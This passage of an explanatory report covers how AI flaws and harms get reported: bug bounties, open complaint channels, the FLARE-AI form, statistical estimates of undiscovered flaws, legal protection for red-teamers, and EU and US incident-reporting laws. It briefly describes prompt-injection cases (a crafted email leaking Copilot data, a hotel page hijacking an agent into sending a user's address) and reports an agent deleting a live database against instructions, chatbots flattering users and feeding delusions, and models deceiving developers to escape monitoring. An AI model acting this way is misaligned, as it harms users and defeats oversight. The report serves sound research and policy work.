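A mistake in these figures has the same effect as a difference in reporting habits. If a developer states that teenagers are 10% of users when they are really 20%, a 25% share of reports will appear to be 2.5 times their share of users when it is really 1.25 times. A developer that wanted to avoid an alarm could overstate the user share of a group that complains a lot, so someone independent would need to be able to check the figures.

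Developers know what language people write in but often don't know a user's race or medical history. Surveys could provide rough estimates. The organizer also has to decide whether to count people or hours of use. If teenagers use the chatbot three times as much as adults, they may suffer more harm per person even though each conversation is as safe as an adult's.

When the sister from the earlier example reports what happened to her brother, the organizer should count the report under his age and language rather than hers. The form would therefore have to ask about the person harmed as well as the person reporting.

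Groups don't have to be demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest grouping patients by the batch of a medicine they received, which could reveal a manufacturing fault. An AI developer could similarly group users by model version. If 5% of users have a new version and send 15% of the reports, the new version probably has a problem, unless people are more likely to complain about it because it is new. The developer would have to record the version with each report and disclose how many users had each version.

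The test can only find differences between groups. The update that caused ChatGPT to flatter people seemed to affect everyone, so it might have tripled the number of complaints without changing any age group's share of them. Comparing reports by version could have detected the problem during the small trial OpenAI ran before release, if enough trial users had sent reports. Once everyone had the update, there was nobody left to compare them with. An analyst could still compare the number of reports before and after the update, but publicity also affects that number.

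The organizer must also name the harm and the groups before running the test. Suppose analysts notice in March that many teenagers are reporting delusions, then test the March reports for that pattern. The 10% limit on false alarms no longer applies, because they chose the pattern after it stood out in the same reports. They can avoid this by testing only the reports that arrive from April onward. Somebody therefore has to read the reports first without looking for a particular harm, and the test is most useful for checking what that reader suspects.

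### Two American reporting systems

The US already has large reporting systems for vaccines and for consumer finance, and they handle a single report very differently.

| | Vaccines (VAERS) | Consumer finance (CFPB) |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Two federal health agencies, the CDC and the FDA | A federal financial regulator |
| Who reports | Patients who choose to, plus manufacturers and health professionals who must | Consumers who choose to |
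| What happens to one report | It joins a national database | The bureau sends it to the company, which has 15 days to respond, or 60 if it needs longer |
| What staff look for across reports | Side effects that appear unusually often | Sudden rises in complaints and possible violations of the law |
| What can follow | Further research and public warnings | Inspections, investigations and lawsuits |

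The finance system does more than VAERS for the person who reports a problem. The CFPB says companies responded on time to 99.6% of the complaints it sent them in 2025. They closed 53% with an explanation and 37% with some remedy other than money, such as correcting a credit record. Fewer than 1% led to a payment. A patient who reports a side effect to VAERS can't expect a remedy, but the report helps show whether a vaccine is dangerous.

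The CFPB's *Life cycle of an enforcement action* lists consumer complaints first among the sources its staff use to decide what to investigate. This suggests that Dai and colleagues' paper on aggregated reporting was too harsh in finding no enforcement that resulted from the bureau's complaint data.

There is also some evidence that staff follow this in practice. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, which oversees the bureau, interviewed 17 of the bureau's supervision and enforcement staff for *Bureau Efforts to Share Consumer Complaint Data Internally Are Generally Effective* (2019). Sixteen relied on complaint data in their work, and some said it helped enforcement by identifying possible violations or supporting leads from inspections. The bureau also had software that detected statistically significant jumps in complaints, and a "Spike Committee" that managed the response.

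So the bureau did look for patterns in complaints, and its staff used complaints in enforcement. But neither source names a case that began with such a pattern, and the 17 employees weren't a random sample. Dai and colleagues may be right that it is hard to point to a specific result. That difficulty is still a problem for a public reporting system, because people have less reason to complain if they can't find out whether complaints change anything.

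The CFPB's ability to find patterns in complaints has probably declined since 2019. Complaints rose from about 352,000 that year to 6.6 million in 2025, and 88% of the 2025 complaints concerned credit reports or similar records. The bureau partly blames AI tools that let people send duplicate and baseless complaints in bulk, and acknowledges that fraudulent complaints make it harder to monitor risks and set priorities. It now tells consumers to dispute errors with the credit reporting company before complaining to the bureau, and plans new identity checks.

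The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has meanwhile been shrinking. It dropped 17 of its 34 active enforcement cases between February and August 2025, according to the trade publication PYMNTS's summary of a report by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office. A later proposal would leave the bureau's complaints team 40% smaller than at the start of 2025, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026).

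According to its *Semi-Annual Report*, the CFPB has also stopped using disparate impact, the legal principle that a policy can be discriminatory because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. The over-representation test measures effects, not intentions, so if it flagged a lender today for rejecting one group unusually often, the bureau would probably want other evidence before acting.

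## What does each approach miss, and can one channel serve both?

Targeted flaw disclosure misses harm nobody thought to look for and failures too rare for a reviewer to reproduce. Open harm reporting misses dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet and harm that victims don't notice. A single form can collect both kinds of report, and researchers released one, FLARE-AI, in July 2026. But staff still have to handle the two kinds differently. FLARE-AI's makers gave no figures on how many people use it.

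### The two approaches side by side

| | Targeted flaw disclosure | Open harm reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Researchers who join a program, or testers the organizer picks | Anyone the system affects, including users' relatives |
| What counts | Kinds of flaw the organizer listed beforehand | Any experience the person considers harmful |
| Proof required | Usually a demonstration that staff can repeat | The person's own account, which others may support |
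| Incentive | Money, reputation or paid work | Usually just the hope that someone will fix the problem |
| What the organizer acts on | One flaw | A pattern across many reports |
| Timing | Before release, or before an attacker finds the flaw | After release, once people have had bad experiences |
| Typical blind spots | Harm without an attacker, rare failures, effects that build up over weeks | Unused exploits, harm that victims can't see, people who don't report |

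Many of the other differences come from the standard of proof. A company pays bounties for individual reports, so it wants each one to be convincing by itself. A harm report can be weaker because other people may supply the rest of the evidence.

This also makes duplicate reports more useful in open harm reporting than in a bounty, where a second report of a flaw takes staff time and earns the finder nothing. Repeated reports of the same harm show that there is a pattern, so a company that discards them loses that evidence.

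### One bad conversation in 200

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every 200 conversations. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires an attack on an agent to work at least half the time. A similar rule would exclude this failure, which happens at a hundredth of the required rate. A reviewer who tried ten times would have about a 5% chance of seeing it.

If a service handles 10 million conversations a day and one in 200 goes wrong, that is 50,000 failures a day. Even if only one affected person in 1,000 complained, staff would get 50 reports a day.

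Testing before release could miss this failure too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model gets through 520 test prompts without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 174, at 95% confidence. A model that fails one time in 200 has about a 7% chance of passing all 520 (0.995⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.07). If it fails one time in 1,000, that chance rises to 59%, but the same service would still have 10,000 failures a day.

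These figures hold only if the test prompts resemble ordinary conversations, and they often don't. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. By Kaur's measures, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real questions. A clean result on such tests is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use. The mismatch isn't necessarily a fault in the tests, since real attackers don't write like ordinary users either.

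Developers have better options than writing more test prompts. For example, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a particular bad behavior, then use the highest probabilities to forecast how likely that behavior is with up to about 1,000 times as many queries.

Another option is to simulate how people will use a model after its release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) evaluates this method on GPT-5.4. In six of nine categories of forbidden content, simulation estimated the model's real failure rate better than difficult prompts drawn from past use did. It did better in all four categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only two of the other five.

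Both methods should help with rare failures, but only after someone has identified the behavior to measure. A company can't forecast how often its chatbot will agree that a neighbor's router is sending signals if nobody has thought to measure that.

### An exploit nobody has used

A severe exploit that nobody has used produces no harm reports, however many people use the product. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, even if the user never clicked anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classifies this flaw, known as EchoLeak, as a demonstration because nobody has documented harm to customers.

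If Microsoft had relied on harm reports, it could have learned of EchoLeak only after a theft. Even then, the victims might not have reported it, because people often can't tell that their data has been copied.

The registry also includes the opposite kind of case. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. There was no attacker, so a search for ways to hijack the agent could have missed the problem, but the person whose database was deleted had a clear reason to report it.

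### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

After a round of testing, a company wants to know how many flaws remain. One way to estimate this is capture-recapture, a method from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, researchers catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If 30% of the fish in the second catch are marked, the first catch was probably about 30% of all the fish.

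The method also works with two teams looking for flaws. Suppose the first team finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 30 flaws are about 30% of the total, so there are about 100. In general, the estimate is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers the two teams found and *m* is the number they have in common. Here 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100. The teams have found 58 different flaws between them, which leaves about 42.

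Software inspectors have used capture-recapture since Eick and colleagues treated each inspector's list of defects as a sample, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026). Researchers are now trying the method on AI agents, and *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for using it on incomplete logs.

The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. The Chapman estimate, a common correction for small samples, gives (41 × 31 ÷ 13) − 1, or about 97 flaws, with a 95% range of roughly 65 to 129 by the usual formula. A bigger problem is that the estimate depends on how the teams searched. In each of these invented cases, the teams report 40 and 30 flaws.

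| What went wrong | Flaws in common | Estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams mostly found the easy flaws | 16 | 75 | 100 |
| The teams divided the work between them | 4 | 300 | 100 |
| Ten of the second team's flaws weren't real | 12 | 100 | About 67 |
| Both teams ignored 200 harms of another kind | 12 | 100 | 300 |

The second case resembles an experiment in the Lean paper that used two automated methods to find the same set of citations, one searching by label and the other by name. Only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, partly because an author who cites a result one way doesn't need to cite it the other way too. The small overlap inflated the estimate of how many citations both methods had missed.

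The last case matters most for AI. If two teams of security specialists found the same 100 ways to attack a chatbot, the formula would give a total of 100, with nothing left to find. It would give the same total if the chatbot also gave bad medical advice in Tagalog and fed users' delusions. Neither team had any chance of finding those harms, so the overlap between their lists contains no information about them.

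Adding more teams with the same instructions doesn't help. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that human and automated attackers who work from the developers' list of harms can't find a harm the list omits. In a current open model, Gaikwad found harms that appeared with non-English prompts and that English tests missed. Gaikwad proposes recruiting evaluators who use the system in different settings from its developers.

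The formula doesn't work if the two catches are a red team's findings and a collection of users' harm reports, because the flaws that are easiest for one group to find may be nearly impossible for the other. Suppose the red team finds 40 flaws, users' reports reveal 30, and only one is on both lists. The formula would give a meaningless total of 1,200. The tiny overlap would still be useful to know, since it would suggest that the company can't use either group as a substitute for the other.

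### Do testers look where people get hurt?

Several recent studies have compared what security specialists look for with what goes wrong in practice. None compares a red team's findings with users' complaints about the same product, which would be the most direct test.

Kumar and colleagues came fairly close for AI agents. They collected 487 public records of agent failures and vulnerabilities from 2022 to 2026 and sorted them by how each became public.

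| How it became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability or threat | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The flaws researchers report seem to hurt people very rarely, perhaps because researchers reported some of them in time. Failures without an attacker often become public because they hurt someone, so the registry probably lacks many near misses.

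The mix also depends on who publishes. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 core records. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the counts to estimate how often agents fail. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

Their comparison with InjecAgent, an existing set of 1,054 tests for AI agents, is more useful. Every InjecAgent test involves an instruction planted by an attacker, so none covers the kind of failure in the registry's 92 records without an attacker, such as an agent running a destructive command or publishing something unprompted. InjecAgent was designed to test prompt injection, and a company would be wrong to treat a good score as evidence that it could safely leave an agent in charge of a live database.

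Experts' priorities also differ from those suggested by public incident records. OWASP, an organization that publishes lists of software security risks, surveyed about 29 practitioners for its 2026 list of risks from language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared the practitioners' ranking of 20 risks with one based on 6,639 records.

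The practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it ranked 12th in the records. They ranked misinformation 13th, but it was second in the records. The two rankings had an agreement score of 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so they may agree no better than chance.

The experts could still be right. Companies actively defend against prompt injection, so fewer attacks succeed and reach the records. The experts also ranked the poisoning of an agent's stored memory fourth, although the records contain almost no examples. Lambros and Wilson attribute the shortage of examples to how new the threat is. A list based only on recorded harm would give little warning of such threats.

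The records aren't a good substitute for harm reports either. About 95% came from databases of software vulnerabilities. Misinformation ranks high because of the much smaller group of records on AI harms and controversies, and the researchers hadn't measured how accurately their software sorted those. They gave the experts' votes three-quarters of the weight in a combined ranking, which seems sensible for data this uneven. Misinformation is seventh in OWASP's published list.

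These studies suggest that security specialists spend much of their effort on attackers, although many recorded harms involve no attacker. The size of this gap for any particular chatbot is unknown.

### Two proposals for collecting reports

Longpre and Appel want companies to accept more kinds of reports and share them, while Dai and colleagues want somebody to combine the reports and act on the patterns they find.

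In a 2025 proposal summarized in Longpre and Appel's post, 34 authors ask AI companies to consider extending their bounties beyond security to safety and trustworthiness, and to let people report anonymously while discussing the flaw with staff. A standard report would identify the system and the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and list the policies it violates.

They also propose a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to everyone who might need to act. This could include several model developers, the companies that host their models, makers of apps built on them, and government agencies. The center would also decide how long to wait before telling the public about sensitive flaws, and handle requests for more time.

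The best argument for such a center is that different developers' models often share flaws. Suppose a jailbreak works on models from five companies and its finder tells only one. That company fixes its model and publishes the details, as a responsible software company would. Attackers can then try the same method on the other four, which have had no warning. CERT/CC already coordinates cases like this for ordinary software.

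A center would also save reporters time. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling out the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. Many people don't bother. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, a director at the university's Software Engineering Institute, says that someone who spots a problem in one model usually isn't checking whether other companies' products share it.

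Dai and colleagues want individual reports, a way to combine them to evaluate the system, and a commitment to act on what the combined reports reveal. They call flaw disclosure an important starting point, but in their view it can supply only the individual reports. They make an exception for the bias bounty of Globus-Harris and colleagues, in which accepted submissions repair a shared model.

The two proposals differ less than they seem to. Dai and colleagues write that an open reporting channel "can—and likely should" use much of the machinery in the 2025 proposal. They describe their own proposal as narrower because it covers only reporting systems that look for patterns and act on them.

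Longpre and Appel differ from Dai and colleagues mainly in what they think a report is for. Longpre and Appel mostly have in mind a researcher who has found a flaw and needs to get the details to the people who can fix it, so they want the researcher to measure how often the bad output appears. Dai and colleagues are thinking of people who know only what happened to them and couldn't supply that figure.

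Dai and colleagues accept that reports of this kind have serious weaknesses. The reports are one-sided, because people seldom report that a system worked well, and a system with few users won't attract enough reports. People may not know the channel exists or may find it too much trouble to use. Dai and colleagues think the only way to find out how bad these problems are is to run such a channel.

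### What the FLARE-AI survey found

Longpre and other researchers have since built part of the 2025 proposal as FLARE-AI. Before designing it, they surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The systems' forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The table compares some of these systems with FLARE-AI.

| System | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Shares reports with others |
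|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI content reports | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| Anthropic vulnerability form | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's content form, the one meant for ordinary users, was the only one of the 12 systems with no anonymity, no sharing and no route to public disclosure. Someone who reports a security flaw to OpenAI is therefore more likely to see the problem made public than someone who reports harm from a conversation.

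Most forms asked only for the model's name, or left other details to an open text box. Developers told the researchers they also needed the version, the user's location and whether they had used the website, an app or direct access through code. These details help engineers reproduce a single flaw. The version would also help an analyst check whether an update had caused a rise in complaints.

Between June and August 2025, the researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. The experts included 14 academics, nine people from AI developers, and staff from incident databases, bounty platforms and policy groups. The list contains no patient or consumer organizations. Security researchers tried early versions by filing reports of real flaws they had found, but the paper describes no similar trial with ordinary users.

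The experts who file reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted enough detail to act. The compromise is a form with six required fields that adds questions based on earlier answers.

Academics also pointed out that flattery from a chatbot may look like a minor problem for one person but become serious across millions of users. The form therefore has separate severity ratings for harm to individuals and to society. This is useful, though a person who has seen only one case will have to guess at the rating for society.

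### How a report moves through FLARE-AI

A reporter first answers the two questions about harm and bad intent that separate incidents from vulnerabilities, then a third about child sexual abuse material. If they answer yes to the third, the website directs them to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal.

The other two answers determine which questions come next. For example, one researcher found that a hotel's web page could make a ChatGPT agent send a user's address to a stranger. She tested it only on her own account, so it hasn't harmed anyone, but a criminal could use it. Because her report is about a vulnerability, she gets questions about what an attacker would need.

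In the case of the man whose chatbot fed his fear of his neighbors, by contrast, harm has happened and no attacker was involved, so his sister would file an incident report. FLARE-AI has a place for her report, unlike OpenAI's safety bounty. She could choose psychological harm from a list, describe the conversations in her own words and skip the optional technical questions.

The FLARE-AI website suggests recipients, which may include developers, security agencies and incident databases, and the reporter chooses which ones receive the report. Each of those gets a file in a standard, machine-readable format. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

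One possible recipient is the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate vulnerability reports. Carnegie Mellon University says its specialists will review reports sent there and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with every affected developer. They can also issue a CVE number, the standard reference for a known vulnerability. This would work better for the hotel flaw if agents from other companies can be hijacked in the same way.

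### What one form leaves undone

FLARE-AI solves a problem for researchers who know what they have found but not where to send it. It also spares the sister from deciding whether her brother's illness counts as a "vulnerability". But Zhu and colleagues described it on July 1, 2026, as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations. They did not say how many reports people had filed or whether any had led to a fix. They left for later the question of whether the form increases reporting or speeds up triage.

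People also have to know a reporting channel exists. In the survey, many AI researchers did not know about reporting options that companies already offered. A worried relative is even less likely to find a website built by academics, unless chatbot companies link to it from their products.

If people do find FLARE-AI, making reports easier to send could add to the flood of reports that bounty programs already receive. Suppose someone uses an AI tool to write a plausible but false report and sends it to 12 organizations with one click. If each spends half an hour checking it, they lose six hours of staff time in total. A shared center could check the report once for everyone, but FLARE-AI only passes reports on.

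The hardest problem is storage. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces that risk by keeping no copies of reports, but this means it can't detect when 300 families describe the same problem. OpenAI might receive 200 of their reports and an incident database 150, with some families writing to both, and neither would have the total. Each report has its own identifying number, so the recipients could remove the duplicates if they agreed to compare their lists.

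Even a complete collection of reports wouldn't contain each group's share of users, which the test for over-represented groups requires.

The answers to the first two questions on the form could be used to sort reports and avoid the storage problem. Reports of flaws that an attacker could exploit could go confidentially to the affected companies and CERT/CC, with no central copy needed. Reports of harm that involved no attacker could go into a shared database, with names removed and the model version and date attached. Some reports would be hard to sort, such as one about a harmful conversation that also reveals a way past a safeguard. But the sister's report contains little that an attacker could use, so there is no good security reason to keep it out of the shared database.

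## Who protects reporters, and who must act on a report?

Companies' promises not to sue testers mostly cover security research, and no company can promise that prosecutors won't bring charges. The EU and California require developers to report certain serious incidents to the authorities, and New York will do so from January 2027. None of these laws entitles ordinary people to an answer when they report harm. In two cases in 2026, government bodies learned nearly three months late what an AI agent had done on their websites.

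### What a tester risks

The penalty researchers are most likely to face is a closed account. To find out whether a chatbot will explain how to build a weapon, a researcher has to ask it, and companies' terms of service generally forbid asking. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended people doing public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often, and repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem".

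The paper draws on its authors' own experience and conversations with colleagues, and it withholds most details to protect the people concerned. It therefore can't show how common suspensions are. Even when no one is suspended, researchers who fear losing an account they need for other work may pick milder subjects, such as text instead of images, or share their findings only with close contacts.

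Lawsuits are a more remote risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorization or goes beyond the access they have. A developer could argue that a jailbreak does this. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the law narrowly, holding that people who are entitled to see information don't exceed their access by using it for a forbidden purpose. A researcher who types a forbidden prompt into her own account is probably safer than one who opens another customer's chats.

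Copyright law is a second possible basis for a suit. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a model's safeguards might count as such a measure. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against it, finding that their difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms.

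When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, the company tried to get the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into OpenAI's model amounted to hacking.

Some of these laws also carry criminal penalties. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced four years earlier that it would no longer seek charges under the computer fraud law for good-faith security research, which the policy defines as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability". That definition fits a researcher who hijacks her own agent through a hotel's web page much better than one who measures how often a chatbot endorses a delusion. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors or other countries.

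Even with good intentions, someone who tests whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material may commit a crime if it does, and another by attaching the image to a report. Longpre and colleagues found in their FLARE-AI survey that few reporting systems gave any guidance on this.

People who report harm from ordinary use face much less legal risk. The sister who sent in her brother's conversations hadn't tried to get past any safeguard, and neither had he. Her main worry would be his privacy, since the conversations reveal his illness.

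### A promise not to sue or ban

A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two such promises. Both would cover research into ordinary security flaws and any behavior the companies' usage policies forbid.

The first protection is legal. The company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who follows its disclosure rules. It would treat their research as authorized under the computer fraud law and would not claim that they illegally bypassed its safeguards. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

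Under the second promise, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers, offer an appeal to those whose accounts it suspended, and reinstate any accounts it had suspended wrongly. It couldn't refuse research on the grounds that the results might embarrass it.

In return, researchers would test only the permitted systems, report what they found promptly and avoid harming users. Anyone who came across another person's data would have to stop, report it and delete all copies.

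Companies' existing promises were narrower and mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher who had just embarrassed either company couldn't put much trust in its promise. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though it left the scope unclear.

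A later policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found that none of seven leading developers fully protected outside research. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress encourages companies to protect security researchers but has done nothing similar for people studying AI safety.

To help fill the gap, the bounty platform HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard promise of legal protection in January 2026, which organizations can make to people who test their AI systems in good faith. According to CyberScoop, it covers AI safety and unintended outputs, which older promises often left out. Companies could use it instead of writing their own terms, and testers could avoid hiring a lawyer to read each company's version.

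But a shared safe harbor text protects testers only where an organization has adopted it. Even then, disputes can remain. HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research excludes research done for extortion, and under its terms people should ask before doing anything borderline. If the two sides disagree about good faith, they should follow common security practice. That is a better standard than the company's sole discretion, but AI testing has less common practice to draw on. Researchers still disagree about whether to warn a developer before publishing and whether to release the prompts they used.

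An AI company's promise not to sue a researcher doesn't bind anyone else. If her test makes an agent attack a hotel's real website, the hotel can still sue her, which is one reason to test on a page she controls. A company also can't waive criminal law, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to provide their own protection for responsible tests that might produce illegal content.

### Why developers hold back

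A researcher's jailbreak attempt can look the same as a criminal's. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts a month for dangerous requests, and 50 of them belong to researchers. If the company spares everyone who claims to be doing research, the users behind the other 9,950 accounts will learn to make the same claim. Checking all 10,000 claims at half an hour each would take staff 5,000 hours a month.

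Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or nonprofits vet researchers beforehand. Each institution would give its researchers access that the company could trace, and would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. In the example above, the company would have to recognize 50 approved accounts instead of checking 10,000 claims. However, a company might accept only a few institutions, or only friendly ones.

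The proposal also argues that a safe harbor wouldn't help criminals, because it protects only those who can show afterward that they followed the rules. This is convincing for lawsuits, since a court can look back at what somebody did, but less so for account bans. Bans are meant to stop people before they get a dangerous answer, such as instructions for making a pathogen, which a later appeal can't take back.

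Vetting testers first therefore seems right for biological weapons, where OpenAI and Anthropic already do it. The case for vetting is much weaker for someone checking whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Tagalog, because wrongly admitting that person would do the company very little harm.

### Who decides when the public finds out?

A tester protected from lawsuits may still have to keep quiet. In the private biology programs at OpenAI and Anthropic, testers sign nondisclosure agreements, so the company largely decides what the public learns. Coordinated disclosure usually sets a date for publication instead. Longpre and colleagues describe 90 days as the usual wait before a researcher may publish. CERT/CC's default is 45 days, whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw.

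A publication deadline is useful mainly because it hurries the company. Suppose criminals have found a flaw on their own and use it against two people a day. If nobody could publish the flaw, the company would take 300 days to fix it, and there would be 600 victims. With a 90-day deadline, the company might fix it on day 80, after 160 victims. If the company misses the deadline, publication might raise the number of victims to 20 a day, and the fix might take another 30 days. The total would then be 780 victims, with 180 before publication and 600 after.

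With these invented numbers, the deadline reduces the expected number of victims if the company meets it more than about 29% of the time. That is easy when the fix is a line of code but harder when an AI developer has to retrain a model, so 45 days could be too short for many flaws in model behavior.

Keeping a jailbreak secret for a long time is easier to defend when it is biological, because a single use could do enormous harm. The secrecy still lets a slow company escape criticism.

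When no attacker is involved, as with a chatbot that encourages delusions, a 90-day wait mostly prolongs the harm. The company might still need a few days to check that the report is true.

A company could also take a middle course by publishing the affected system, the flaw's severity, and the dates on which it learned of the flaw and fixed it, while withholding the method of attack. Outsiders could then see whether the company acts quickly. A nondisclosure agreement that forbids even this protects the company's reputation as well as the public.

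People who receive reports told the FLARE-AI researchers that they need to know whether a finder has gone public or is about to, because it affects which reports they handle first. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google asked about this.

### Who may report, and what they get back

So far the company has been free to ignore a report. The laws below change that in some cases, but they mostly require developers to report to governments.

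| Rule | Who reports | To whom | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems must | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the European Commission |
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to believe somebody has broken the Act may | A market surveillance authority | Take the complaint into account |
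| EU AI Act, Article 87 | People who learn of a breach through their work may | Their organization or a competent authority | Acknowledge the report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers must, and members of the public may | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Review developers' reports and publish combined information yearly from 2027 |
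| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers must, from January 2027 | The state | Publish annual reports |

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident to a market surveillance authority, a national regulator that checks products on sale. Serious incidents include those that lead to a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within ten days if someone has died and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

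Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, Article 73 applies to almost no systems yet.

A general chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, but Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. That duty began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines a year later. If a chatbot contributed to a user's psychosis, its developer might have to report the case, but only if it learned of the case and accepted that its model was a cause.

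Article 85 is the closest the Act comes to open harm reporting. Since August 2026 anyone may complain, without being a customer or an expert, but the complaint has to be about a breach of the Act, and harm alone isn't enough. The sister could precisely describe what happened to her brother and still not know which article, if any, the company had broken.

The authority must take her complaint into account, and under EU product law it must consider complaints when choosing what to inspect, so officials have a reason to notice when 300 families write about the same product. But they don't have to count the complaints, compare groups of users or publish the results, and the Act doesn't require them to tell her what they decided. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, a regulator must inform people of the progress and outcome of their complaints.

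Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects employees, contractors and others who report breaches they learned of at work. A red-teamer working under contract would probably qualify, and a nondisclosure agreement can't remove that protection if the red-teamer reasonably believes the report is necessary to reveal a breach. A jailbreak isn't necessarily a breach of the Act, so the directive doesn't give red-teamers a general right to publish flaws. The AI Office has run an online channel for whistleblowers since November 2025.

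The sister doesn't work for the company, so Article 87 doesn't help her. A worker who reported the same problem as a breach of the Act would normally get a reply within three months, while the sister might never get one.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers, which train models with extremely large amounts of computing power, to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

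The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A chatbot that reinforces one man's fear of his neighbors wouldn't qualify unless the consequences became much worse.

The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for anyone to report a critical safety incident. The office must review reports from developers, but it may choose whether to review those from the public, and it has no duty to reply. From 2027, it must publish anonymized, combined information every year about the incidents it has reviewed, so public reports it doesn't review will be left out.

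Insiders also have stronger rights than outsiders when they report a problem. A large developer must let its employees report certain dangers anonymously inside the company, and must give the person who reported monthly updates on its investigation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers can already register. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. When the governor signed the law, the state promised that a new oversight office would issue annual reports, but it did not promise replies to people who say a chatbot has harmed them.

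These laws are reasonable if their purpose is to warn governments of catastrophes. An emergency office that had to investigate every bad chatbot conversation might miss an incident that threatened thousands of people. But the laws leave reports of ordinary harm to the companies' feedback forms, and no law described here requires anyone to look for patterns in those reports.

### Two public bodies that learned late

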